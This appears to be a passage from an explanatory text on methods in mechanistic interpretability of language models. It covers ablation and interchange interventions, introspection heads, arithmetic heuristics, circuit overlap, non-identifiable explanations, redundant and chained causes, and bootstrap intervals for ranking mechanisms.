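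David Plaut argued in 1995 that a double dissociation can arise without separate modules. He simulated damage to an artificial network that mapped written words to their meanings. The whole network took part in reading every word, but damage to one set of connections impaired abstract words more, and severe damage to another set, which refined the network's first estimate of a meaning, impaired concrete words more. Concrete words had richer meanings in the simulation, so they gained more from this refinement. The two sets of connections did different things, but neither was a module for one type of word.

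In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording raised a different problem by applying neuroscientists' methods to a simulated microprocessor. They disabled its transistors one at a time while it ran three video games, and found that some were necessary for only one game. The transistors carry out small general operations, such as steps in an addition, and one game may happen to depend on an operation that the others can do without. A researcher who saw only the ablation results could wrongly conclude that a transistor was specific to Donkey Kong.

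Double dissociations are still useful despite both objections. They are good evidence that the parts of a system contribute differently to the two tasks, as they did in Plaut's network, but they do not show that each part exists for one task. Researchers who study artificial networks can repeat a removal at many strengths, which is rarely possible with patients. If the crossed pattern appears only after severe damage, as it did for concrete words in Plaut's simulation, they should be slower to infer specialisation.

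The best reply to Jonas and Kording is to test more behaviours and to choose them by the operations they require. Three games are a tiny sample of what a processor can do. A transistor that looks specific to Donkey Kong should also matter for an unrelated program that needs the same kind of addition. But part of the objection still holds, because even testing every removal on every behaviour wouldn't show what a component computes, and finding that out requires an interchange intervention.

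### Removing two terms in a study of introspection

Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) used both deletions and swaps in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They defined introspection narrowly, as a model's ability to report a change to its own activations. Each prompt listed ten tokens. They added a concept vector to the activations at one of these tokens, or at none, and asked the model to name the affected position or answer "none". The prompt text was the same whether or not they added a vector.

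Zou and colleagues identified two groups of heads in each of three models. The 32 gate heads affect whether the model reports any position. The one or two router heads, which sit in a later layer, affect which position it reports. As a control, they compared the gate heads with ten random draws of 32 heads from the same layers. The gate heads changed the reports more.

On average, the Qwen model answered "none" in 37.7% of runs with an injected vector. When Zou and colleagues gave the router heads their outputs from a run without an injection, this rose to 49.3%. When they did the same to the gate heads, while still supplying router outputs from injected runs, it rose to 76.3%. Together, the 32 gate heads matter more than the two router heads for whether the model reports a change, but the routers had the larger effect per head (5.8 percentage points against 1.2).

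Swapping the heads' outputs separated their roles better than these removals did. Zou and colleagues combined the gate heads' outputs from a run with an injection at one position with the router heads' outputs from a run with an injection at another. The models named the router's position in 38% to 40% of runs and the gate's position in 3% to 5%. The Llama model named the gate's position no more often than positions unrelated to either injection. So the router heads largely determine which position the model reports, although they also somewhat influence whether it reports one.

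The study then looked inside the gate heads. An injection can change a head's attention-weighted sum of values by changing the values or by changing the weights. With V for the values, a for the attention weights and W for the head's output matrix, the change in the output is

Δo = W(ΔV)ᵀa_injected + W(V_clean)ᵀΔa

Zou and colleagues subtracted the value term, the attention term, and both together. The table shows the percentage of times the models named the right position for concepts they normally locate well.

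| | Qwen, 4B | Llama, 8B | Gemma, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 48.3 | 69.3 | 83.7 |
| Attention term removed | 38.8 | 67.8 | 74.1 |
| Value term removed | 4.4 | 54.3 | 13.9 |
| Both removed | 1.4 | 49.8 | 2.6 |
| Joint excess | −6.5 | +3.0 | +1.7 |

In all three models, removing the value term alone lowers accuracy far more than removing the other term alone. The joint excess is less informative because accuracy cannot fall below zero, which in Qwen forces the excess to be −5.1 or lower. Only Llama's accuracy stays well above zero, and there the two terms seem to compensate for each other slightly.

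Even the large gap between the value term and the attention term partly reflects how the equation divides the change in output between them. The value term multiplies the change in values by the *injected* attention weights, so it includes the interaction between the two changes. Suppose an injection raises a value from 1 to 3 and its weight from 0.2 to 0.5, so that the output rises from 0.2 to 1.5. The equation assigns (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1.0 to the value term and 1 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.3 to the attention term. An equally exact equation could use the clean weight in the value term, giving (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4, and the injected value in the attention term, giving 3 × (0.5 − 0.2) = 0.9.

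This could matter a good deal in Qwen, where changes in the keys raise the attention score of the token just after the injection by 1.7 on average, which multiplies its weight by about five before normalisation. Much of the value term's contribution from this token may therefore depend on the change in attention. Zou and colleagues state that their value term includes the interaction, but "removing the attention term" still leaves the attention weights changed. Running the removals with both versions of the equation would show how much of the value term's lead depends on the interaction.

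They also split the value change into components, called modes, and removed either the five largest or all the others. In Llama, removing the five largest lowered accuracy by 11.9 points, while removing the rest lowered it by 2.2, although the rest carried almost half of the output's energy (its squared size). Removing the rest works as a control, since it suggests that a large vector can be subtracted from these heads without much harm. Zou and colleagues warn that the effects of removing these modes "need not add because downstream computation is nonlinear". In Gemma, for example, removing the five largest modes left accuracy at 13.5%, and removing every mode left it at 13.9%.

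### Arithmetic as a collection of heuristics

Researchers can also get the control that a second task provides by sorting the prompts of a single task into groups. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models do arithmetic with a general algorithm, from memory, or by some other means. They studied prompts such as "226 − 68 =" in four models, mainly Llama3-8B, and traced the answers to neurons in the middle and late layers, where about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to recover most of the behaviour.

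Many of these neurons respond to simple numerical patterns. One is active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of answers in that range. For 226 − 68, several neurons with different patterns each raise the score of 158 a little, and together they make it the top answer, though none of them could identify it alone. Nikankin and colleagues called this a "bag of heuristics". Their classification procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons to at least one heuristic.

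If this account is right, disabling the neurons for one heuristic should lower accuracy on prompts that fit its pattern and largely spare the others. To test this, Nikankin and colleagues removed the neurons for each heuristic and measured accuracy on 100 prompts that fit the pattern and 100 that didn't. The network had answered all of these prompts correctly before the removal, so both sets started from the same accuracy. If the network instead used a general algorithm with one shared set of parts, there would be no obvious reason for the removal to lower accuracy more on one set than the other.

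The comparison between prompts is stronger evidence than an overall fall in accuracy, but it has two weaknesses. Some neurons belong to more than one heuristic, so removing one heuristic can damage another. One set of prompts may also be easier to disrupt than the other. Removing the same number of randomly chosen important neurons and testing both sets again would control for this difference.

Later work has not settled the question. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark argued that models of similar size represent numbers on a helix and add them by combining rotations, which is much closer to a general algorithm. This account may overlap with the heuristic one, because a neuron that is active only when both numbers are odd fits a heuristic and also fits a repeating numerical code. Removing neurons with repeating patterns separately from neurons that respond to a single range of numbers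 would be a more direct test than removing everything important for arithmetic. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025), Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle found that the Llama circuit for arithmetic overlapped little with its circuit for picking a later year. This suggests that the model has no single mechanism for numbers, though it doesn't show how the model adds.

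### Cross-task tests of language circuits

Hanna and colleagues included arithmetic as a side test. Their main question came from neuroscience, where some researchers argue that the brain handles the form of language separately from reasoning and world knowledge. In five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters, they compared circuits for formal tasks, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with those for functional tasks, such as IOI or naming a country's capital. For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that recovered at least 85% of the network's performance.

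They then ran each circuit on the other tasks, setting the rest of the network to its values from a corrupted prompt. This tests whether the circuit is sufficient for the other task, not whether it is necessary. In the table, overlap is the number of connections the two circuits share divided by the number found in either circuit. Performance is 0 for a fully corrupted network and 1 for an intact one. All values are medians.

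| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Performance on the other task |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

Formal circuits hardly form a separate group when compared by overlap, but they do when compared by how well they perform on other tasks. This grouping was clearer when Hanna and colleagues built circuits from whole components or neurons instead of connections. The dissociation is still faint, because the typical formal circuit recovers only about a tenth of the performance on another formal task. Circuit size also matters, because some of the largest circuits did best on other tasks, and the largest had over four times as many connections as the smallest.

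As a control, this study compared the overlap between circuits with the overlap expected by chance, which is about 0.015 for two random circuits that each contain 3% of the connections. Nearly all of the real overlaps were significantly higher. This is a weak test, however, because every circuit included all of the network's MLP blocks, so any two circuits would share more connections than a uniform random draw predicts. Hanna and colleagues therefore also excluded the connections that all circuits had in common. This shrank the circuits by half or more but lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

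Hardy and Padó (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, used a stricter combination of controls. They asked whether language models contain features that detect ungrammatical sentences and make the model less likely to produce them. To find candidates, they used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They selected the features that were more active on ungrammatical sentences than on grammatical ones differing by a single word.

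Removing real violation detectors should make ungrammatical sentences more likely and leave grammatical ones alone. Hardy and Padó turned this into three criteria and compared each removal with the removal of equally many random features:

- Ungrammatical sentences become more likely.
- The likelihood of grammatical sentences hardly changes.
- Ungrammatical sentences gain more than grammatical ones.

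They tested 13 grammatical phenomena in six models. Depending on the model, between 6 and 13 phenomena met the first criterion, so a study using only that criterion would have appeared to succeed. Only one phenomenon in one model, GPT-2 small, met all three criteria with statistical significance. For subject–verb agreement in that model, removing the selected features raised the log-likelihood of ungrammatical sentences by 0.26 and that of grammatical ones by 0.23. Removing random features lowered both by about 0.02. The selected features therefore had a larger effect than random ones, but the effect was not specific to grammatical violations.

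The third criterion is stricter than its description suggests, because Hardy and Padó's formula compares the likelihoods of the two sentences *after* the removal, not how much each one changed. A network that gave the grammatical sentence a much higher likelihood before the removal can fail even if the removal narrowed the gap. Comparing the changes instead shows that the targeted removals in GPT-2 small favoured ungrammatical sentences in 12 of the 13 phenomena, each time by more than the random removals did. Some of these shifts were tiny, and the figures come from whichever layer passed the most criteria. But they are consistent with a more moderate conclusion than "no detectors", namely that the network has features that tend to respond more to violations and also affect the likelihood it assigns to sentences in general.

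## Testing whether the ranking and the explanation hold up

Which mechanism's removal lowers the score most depends on how the score is defined, whether the prompts make the mechanisms favour different answers, and what replaces a removed component. Even with those choices settled, a different explanation might fit the network equally well, or the removals might have missed a cause. The top mechanism's larger effect could also be due to chance in which prompts were used, or disappear on other inputs.

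### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual interpretability tests single out one explanation. They trained networks small enough to check every candidate explanation, using logic functions as the tasks. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

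They searched this network in two ways. In the first search, they tested every possible circuit by deleting everything outside it and checking whether it still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then looked for logic gates that could describe what each neuron in a circuit was doing, and found an average of about 536 consistent descriptions per circuit. In the second search, they started from an algorithm and looked for groups of neurons that behaved like its intermediate steps under interchange interventions. They tried only two algorithms and found 159 perfect matches, with at least one for each.

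The problem grew with the size of the network. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of explanations from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on several logic functions at once lowered the number, though only up to about four functions. Language models are much larger than these networks and do many more tasks, so it's hard to say how many explanations would pass for them. Some of the differences between explanations are probably trivial, as when two circuits differ only by a connection that does nothing.

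The two XOR algorithms do differ in substance. One checks that at least one input is on, checks that the inputs are not both on, and outputs 1 if both checks pass. The other has a detector for "only A is on" and a detector for "only B is on", and outputs 1 if either fires. Suppose both inputs are off 10% of the time, only A is on 20%, only B is on 40%, and both are on 30%. We can delete a check by treating it as always passing, and a detector by treating it as never firing.

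| Algorithm | Part deleted | Accuracy lost (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Two checks | "At least one is on" | 10 |
| Two checks | "Not both are on" | 30 |
| Two detectors | "Only A is on" | 20 |
| Two detectors | "Only B is on" | 40 |

A researcher using the first algorithm would conclude that the check for both inputs matters most, while a researcher using the second would conclude that the detector for B does. Each ranking is correct for its own algorithm. Deleting more parts wouldn't show which algorithm to prefer, because we can only use the drops to rank parts within one explanation, and the two algorithms divide the process into different parts.

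The binding formula has the same limitation. Its positional signal is strong at both ends of the list, so the network might have two positional mechanisms, one that counts from the start and one that counts from the end. Removing both would still cause a drop of 0.28 when the target comes first, but removing either alone might cause a smaller drop than removing the reflexive mechanism (0.26), which would then rank first. Nobody has shown that the network works this way, but the published deletions can't rule it out because they always remove the whole positional term.

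A ranking also doesn't cover components that the explanation leaves out. Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the 118 attention heads of GPT-2 small that are not in the IOI circuit. This lowered the logit difference by 1.44, more than corrupting any single head did. When the circuit's own 26 heads were already corrupted, corrupting the other 118 raised the logit difference by 1.08. The heads outside the circuit therefore help only when the circuit is working, and otherwise do harm.

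### Prediction and control as a standard

One reply is that it doesn't matter how many explanations pass, as long as the chosen one predicts what the network will do and lets people control it. Méloux and colleagues take this reply seriously and cite a recent dispute in which researchers defended a method on these grounds. This is reasonable for an engineer who only wants to switch off a behaviour. Either of the two XOR algorithms will do for predicting outputs, because they give the same output for every input.

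If we accept the reply, however, ranking a mechanism first means only that, of the interventions we have listed, the one on that mechanism changes the output most. The reply also needs evidence that the predictions and the control hold for inputs other than those used to find the explanation.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, provide evidence that a ranking and its explanation may not hold across different prompt templates for the same task. They took 1,000 prompts for a single task, written in several templates, and found a separate circuit for each prompt. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within a group and hardly at all between groups. Circuits also depended on the template in IOI, in a task that involves picking a later year, and in a second small model,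 Pythia-160M. In one case, the researchers patched a circuit from one sentence to encourage plural verbs, but the same patch encouraged singular verbs in another sentence.

One such case shows that control can fail, but not how often. Wu and colleagues go further and argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because a task can have endlessly many templates. This doesn't follow from the number of templates alone, because if new templates kept falling into the same two groups, researchers could finish by describing both circuits. Their results do show how to test the reply, by trying each intervention on templates that were not used to find it.

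### Effects with more than one sufficient cause

Some causes may never appear in a ranking because of how removal tests define a cause. In *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, Aaron Mueller makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. A removal test counts something as a cause if the effect would not have happened without it. This idea goes back to David Hume, and David Lewis made it precise in 1973.
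2. Some effects have two causes, each sufficient by itself. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters.
3. Without Suzy's rock, Billy's would still have broken the bottle, and the reverse is also true. The test therefore counts neither rock as a cause.
4. Redundancy is very common in neural networks.
5. So researchers who remove components one at a time will miss some causes.

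A joint removal solves the problem in the third step. With both rocks removed, the bottle survives, so the pair counts as a cause. But joint removal doesn't tell researchers which components to pair. If one component takes over only after another is removed, conditional co-ablation can find the backup. When two components are always active and each is sufficient, removing either one alone causes no noticeable drop, so researchers have no obvious place to start. Mueller concludes that they may have to search over sets of components.

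Functional labels can be a poor guide in that search. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backup heads in GPT-2 small that most resemble name movers had about the same effect whether or not the name movers were working. Other backup heads did respond, including head 10.2, whose effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31. The effect of head 10.6, on which the two earlier studies disagreed, grew by 0.10.

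Removing both rocks also doesn't show which one broke the bottle. Suppose Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle used to be, which philosophers call preemption. Removing either rock alone still changes nothing and removing both saves the bottle, just as when the rocks land together, but now only Suzy's rock breaks it. Telling the cases apart requires checking whether Billy's rock hit the bottle. The equivalent check for a network is to measure what each component contributes when nothing has been removed. The eight backups in GPT-2 small already contribute to the margin in the intact network, so they are only partly preempted.

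Mueller suggests that ordinary ablation would at least find the preempting cause, but this is true only if the backup is incomplete, because a perfect backup would leave the behaviour unchanged.

The argument is weakest where it infers from redundancy that ablation misses causes. Engineers may be able to prune a network because many of its parts each matter a little, or matter on different inputs. In that case, no two components need be sufficient for the same effect. Mueller concedes that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous sufficient causes in a large language model. He expects that the effects of several causes will often add up, in which case removing any one of them would measurably reduce the total effect. The OR gates that Chen and colleagues later reported in GPT-2 small come close to a demonstration, but cutting connections can't show whether they are simultaneous causes or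 cases of preemption.

Mueller still argues that a faster search doesn't justify missing a few causes. Networks may encode some kinds of feature redundantly more often than others, so the missing causes wouldn't be a random sample. A ranking would then systematically place mechanisms with substitutes too low.

### Chains of causes

The second part of the argument in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* concerns chains, and it too has several steps:

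1. A circuit diagram shows links, for example that A affects B and that B affects the output.
2. It's natural to infer that the output depends on A.
3. This inference can fail. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, the hiker ducks because of the boulder, and the hiker survives because of ducking. But without the boulder the hiker would have survived anyway.
4. The inference is safe if A can set B to every value B might take, and if every path from A to the output runs through B. (This condition comes from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern.)
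5. Neither part of the condition is likely to hold in a neural network, where many neurons influence B and many paths go around it.

It follows that evidence for each link is not evidence that the output depends on the first component in the chain.

Removing two things together doesn't solve this problem. Removing the boulder changes nothing, removing the ducking kills the hiker, and removing both leaves the hiker alive. With survival scored as 1, the single drops are 0 and 1, the joint drop is 0 and the joint excess is −1. The negative excess correctly shows that ducking matters only if there is a boulder. But the boulder still has a drop of zero, and none of these removals shows that it made the hiker duck. Testing that requires removing the boulder and checking whether the hiker still ducks, not whether the hiker survives. Another option is to hide the boulder from the hiker, which removes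 its effect on the ducking but leaves the danger in place.

Earlier researchers had found a circuit for continuing numbered lists in a small model, Pythia 70M. In that circuit, a feature for "the next item in a sequence" appeared in layer 3 with nothing leading into it. Mueller used this feature's activation as the outcome, instead of the model's answer, and found features for particular numbers, which led to features for lists of numbers and then for increasing sequences. A ranking based on the model's answer would have left these features out, although the network uses them to build the "next item" feature, which does affect the answer.

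Chains don't always break this way. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier IOI head that helps detect the repeated name. Every pair had a negative joint excess, as expected for heads in the same chain. The earlier heads also had clear effects on the output when corrupted alone, so the output does depend on the start of this chain.

### An interval for the difference between two drops

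A drop is an average over prompts, and a new set of prompts would give a slightly different average. To decide whether mechanism A really has a larger drop than mechanism B, researchers need an interval for the difference. They can get one by bootstrapping, which means resampling the prompts they already have:

1. For each prompt, measure the drop without A and the drop without B, and subtract the second from the first.
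2. Draw a new set of prompts of the same size at random, with replacement, so that some prompts appear several times and others not at all.
3. Average the differences in the new set.
4. Repeat the last two steps several thousand times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the averages.

Here is an invented example with ten prompts, where the drops are in logit difference:

| Prompt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Mean |
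|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop without A | 1.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 3.1 | 0.5 | 1.10 |
| Drop without B | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.85 |
| Difference | 0.3 | −0.3 | 0.9 | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.6 | −0.5 | −0.1 | 1.9 | −0.1 | 0.25 |

A leads by 0.25, but the interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7, which includes zero, so these prompts don't settle the ranking. A has the larger drop on only five of the ten prompts, and without prompt 9 its lead would shrink to 0.07. If the true lead is 0.25 and other prompts vary as much as these, researchers would need about 65 prompts for an 80% chance of an interval that excludes zero.

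Researchers need to keep each prompt's two drops together when resampling, because prompts with a large drop for A also tend to have a large drop for B. Resampling them separately would ignore this and make the interval about 30% wider. Checking whether separate intervals for A and B overlap has a similar flaw, because they can overlap even when the difference is clear. The same procedure works for the joint excess if researchers calculate it for each prompt before resampling.

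In gemma's music task, position leads the reflexive mechanism by 0.02 for a first target, and a paired interval could also show whether that lead is more than noise. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested both shortened formulas on the same combinations of indices, but they report an interval for each score and not for the difference. The paired interval would apply only to this task and these fitted weights.

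Resampling works better with raw drops than with percentages of each prompt's original score, because one prompt with an extreme percentage could dominate an average. Wu and colleagues describe a sentence for which a circuit of 31 connections had an error of 0.267, while a larger circuit had an error of around 80. They trace such extreme values to prompts on which the intact network barely favours the right answer, so the calculation divides by a number close to zero.

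Prompts that share a template are not fully independent, because the model tends to use similar circuits for them. A thousand prompts from one template may give a narrow confidence interval for that template but little evidence about the task as a whole. With many templates, researchers can resample whole templates instead of single prompts.

### How stable a whole circuit is

When the result is a circuit, researchers can resample the prompts and repeat the entire search. Méloux and colleagues did this 100 times for each combination of three tasks and three models (GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B). The average overlap was 0.561 on the measure that Hanna and colleagues used. At that level, two circuits with 100 connections each would share about 72.

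They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, or about 89 shared connections out of 100. Rewording the prompts gave an average of 0.799, from which they infer that the general mechanism is more robust to rewording than to resampling. But they didn't reword the prompts for subject–verb agreement, so the two averages cover different tasks and the comparison is weak.

Some of the instability comes from the network, because each connection's effect varies across inputs. When Méloux and colleagues measured these effects exactly in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across inputs was often about half the mean. With a fast gradient-based estimate, it was often larger than the mean. A better estimate can therefore remove some of the noise, but not the variation in the effects.

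Wu and colleagues improved one such estimate. The standard method changes the input gradually from the corrupted prompt to the clean one, averages the output's sensitivity to a connection along the way, and multiplies this average by the total change in the connection's activation. Suppose the sensitivity is 4 in the first half and 0 in the second, and the activation changes by 1, only in the second half. The standard method gives the connection a score of 2 × 1 = 2, although its activation never changed while the output was sensitive to it. The new method multiplies sensitivity by change within each step, which gives 4 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. The circuits it found from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped with one another at least as much as the standard method's did.

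Better estimates and more prompts can't solve the problem of multiple explanations. Méloux and colleagues distinguish instability, which may come from too little data, from non-identifiability, which would remain even with unlimited data. The XOR network is an example of non-identifiability because its two algorithms give the same output for every possible input.

### New prompts, lengths and models

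A bootstrap interval applies only to prompts like those in the sample, so even a narrow interval provides no evidence about whether the ranking holds for longer texts, different wording or another model.

To test longer texts, Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote 1,000 filler sentences that give the model nothing to track, such as "this is a known fact", and inserted up to 500 tokens of them between the groups in their lists. With 20 groups, this added up to 10,000 tokens. They reran the interchange interventions on gemma-2-2b-it, using the task about which box contains an object.

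At first, the mix of mechanisms stayed much the same. As the filler grew, the lexical mechanism determined fewer of the replies, while the positional mechanism and the near misses around it accounted for slightly more. The positional signal also became blurrier. With 10,000 tokens of filler, it had almost vanished in the first half of the list, except for the first group, but remained stronger in the second half. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that models may lose track of information in the middle of long texts because they rely relatively more on the positional mechanism as it becomes less reliable over much of the list.

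They describe this as evidence that their model generalises. The same three mechanisms do seem to carry over, but the balance between them changes, and the ranking depends on that balance. They counted replies and did not repeat the deletions from the formula, so we don't know how the three drops would compare in a padded text. Applying the original formula to padded prompts, with its weights unchanged, would show how far its numbers carry over, and refitting it before repeating the deletions would show whether the ranking does too.

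Changes in wording had less effect. Gur-Arieh and colleagues wrote 12 phrasings for each of two tasks, such as "was left in" and "ended up in" for the boxes, and chose one at random for each group. The pattern stayed the same in both models they tested. This need not conflict with the finding that different templates use different circuits, because Wu and colleagues compared which connections the network uses, whereas the binding experiments tested which signals reach the last token. Different connections could deliver the same signal, so an explanation in terms of mechanisms may still hold after a change of wording that alters the circuit. The example phrasings keep the object before the box, so they are a fairly easy test.

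When researchers test a ranking on new models, the variety of models matters more than the number. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, but all nine come from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families and use RoPE throughout. The ranking was different in the hybrid models that Enouen and Galhotra studied. A tenth model with standard RoPE would therefore have added little, while a single hybrid would have shown that the ranking depends on how a model encodes position.
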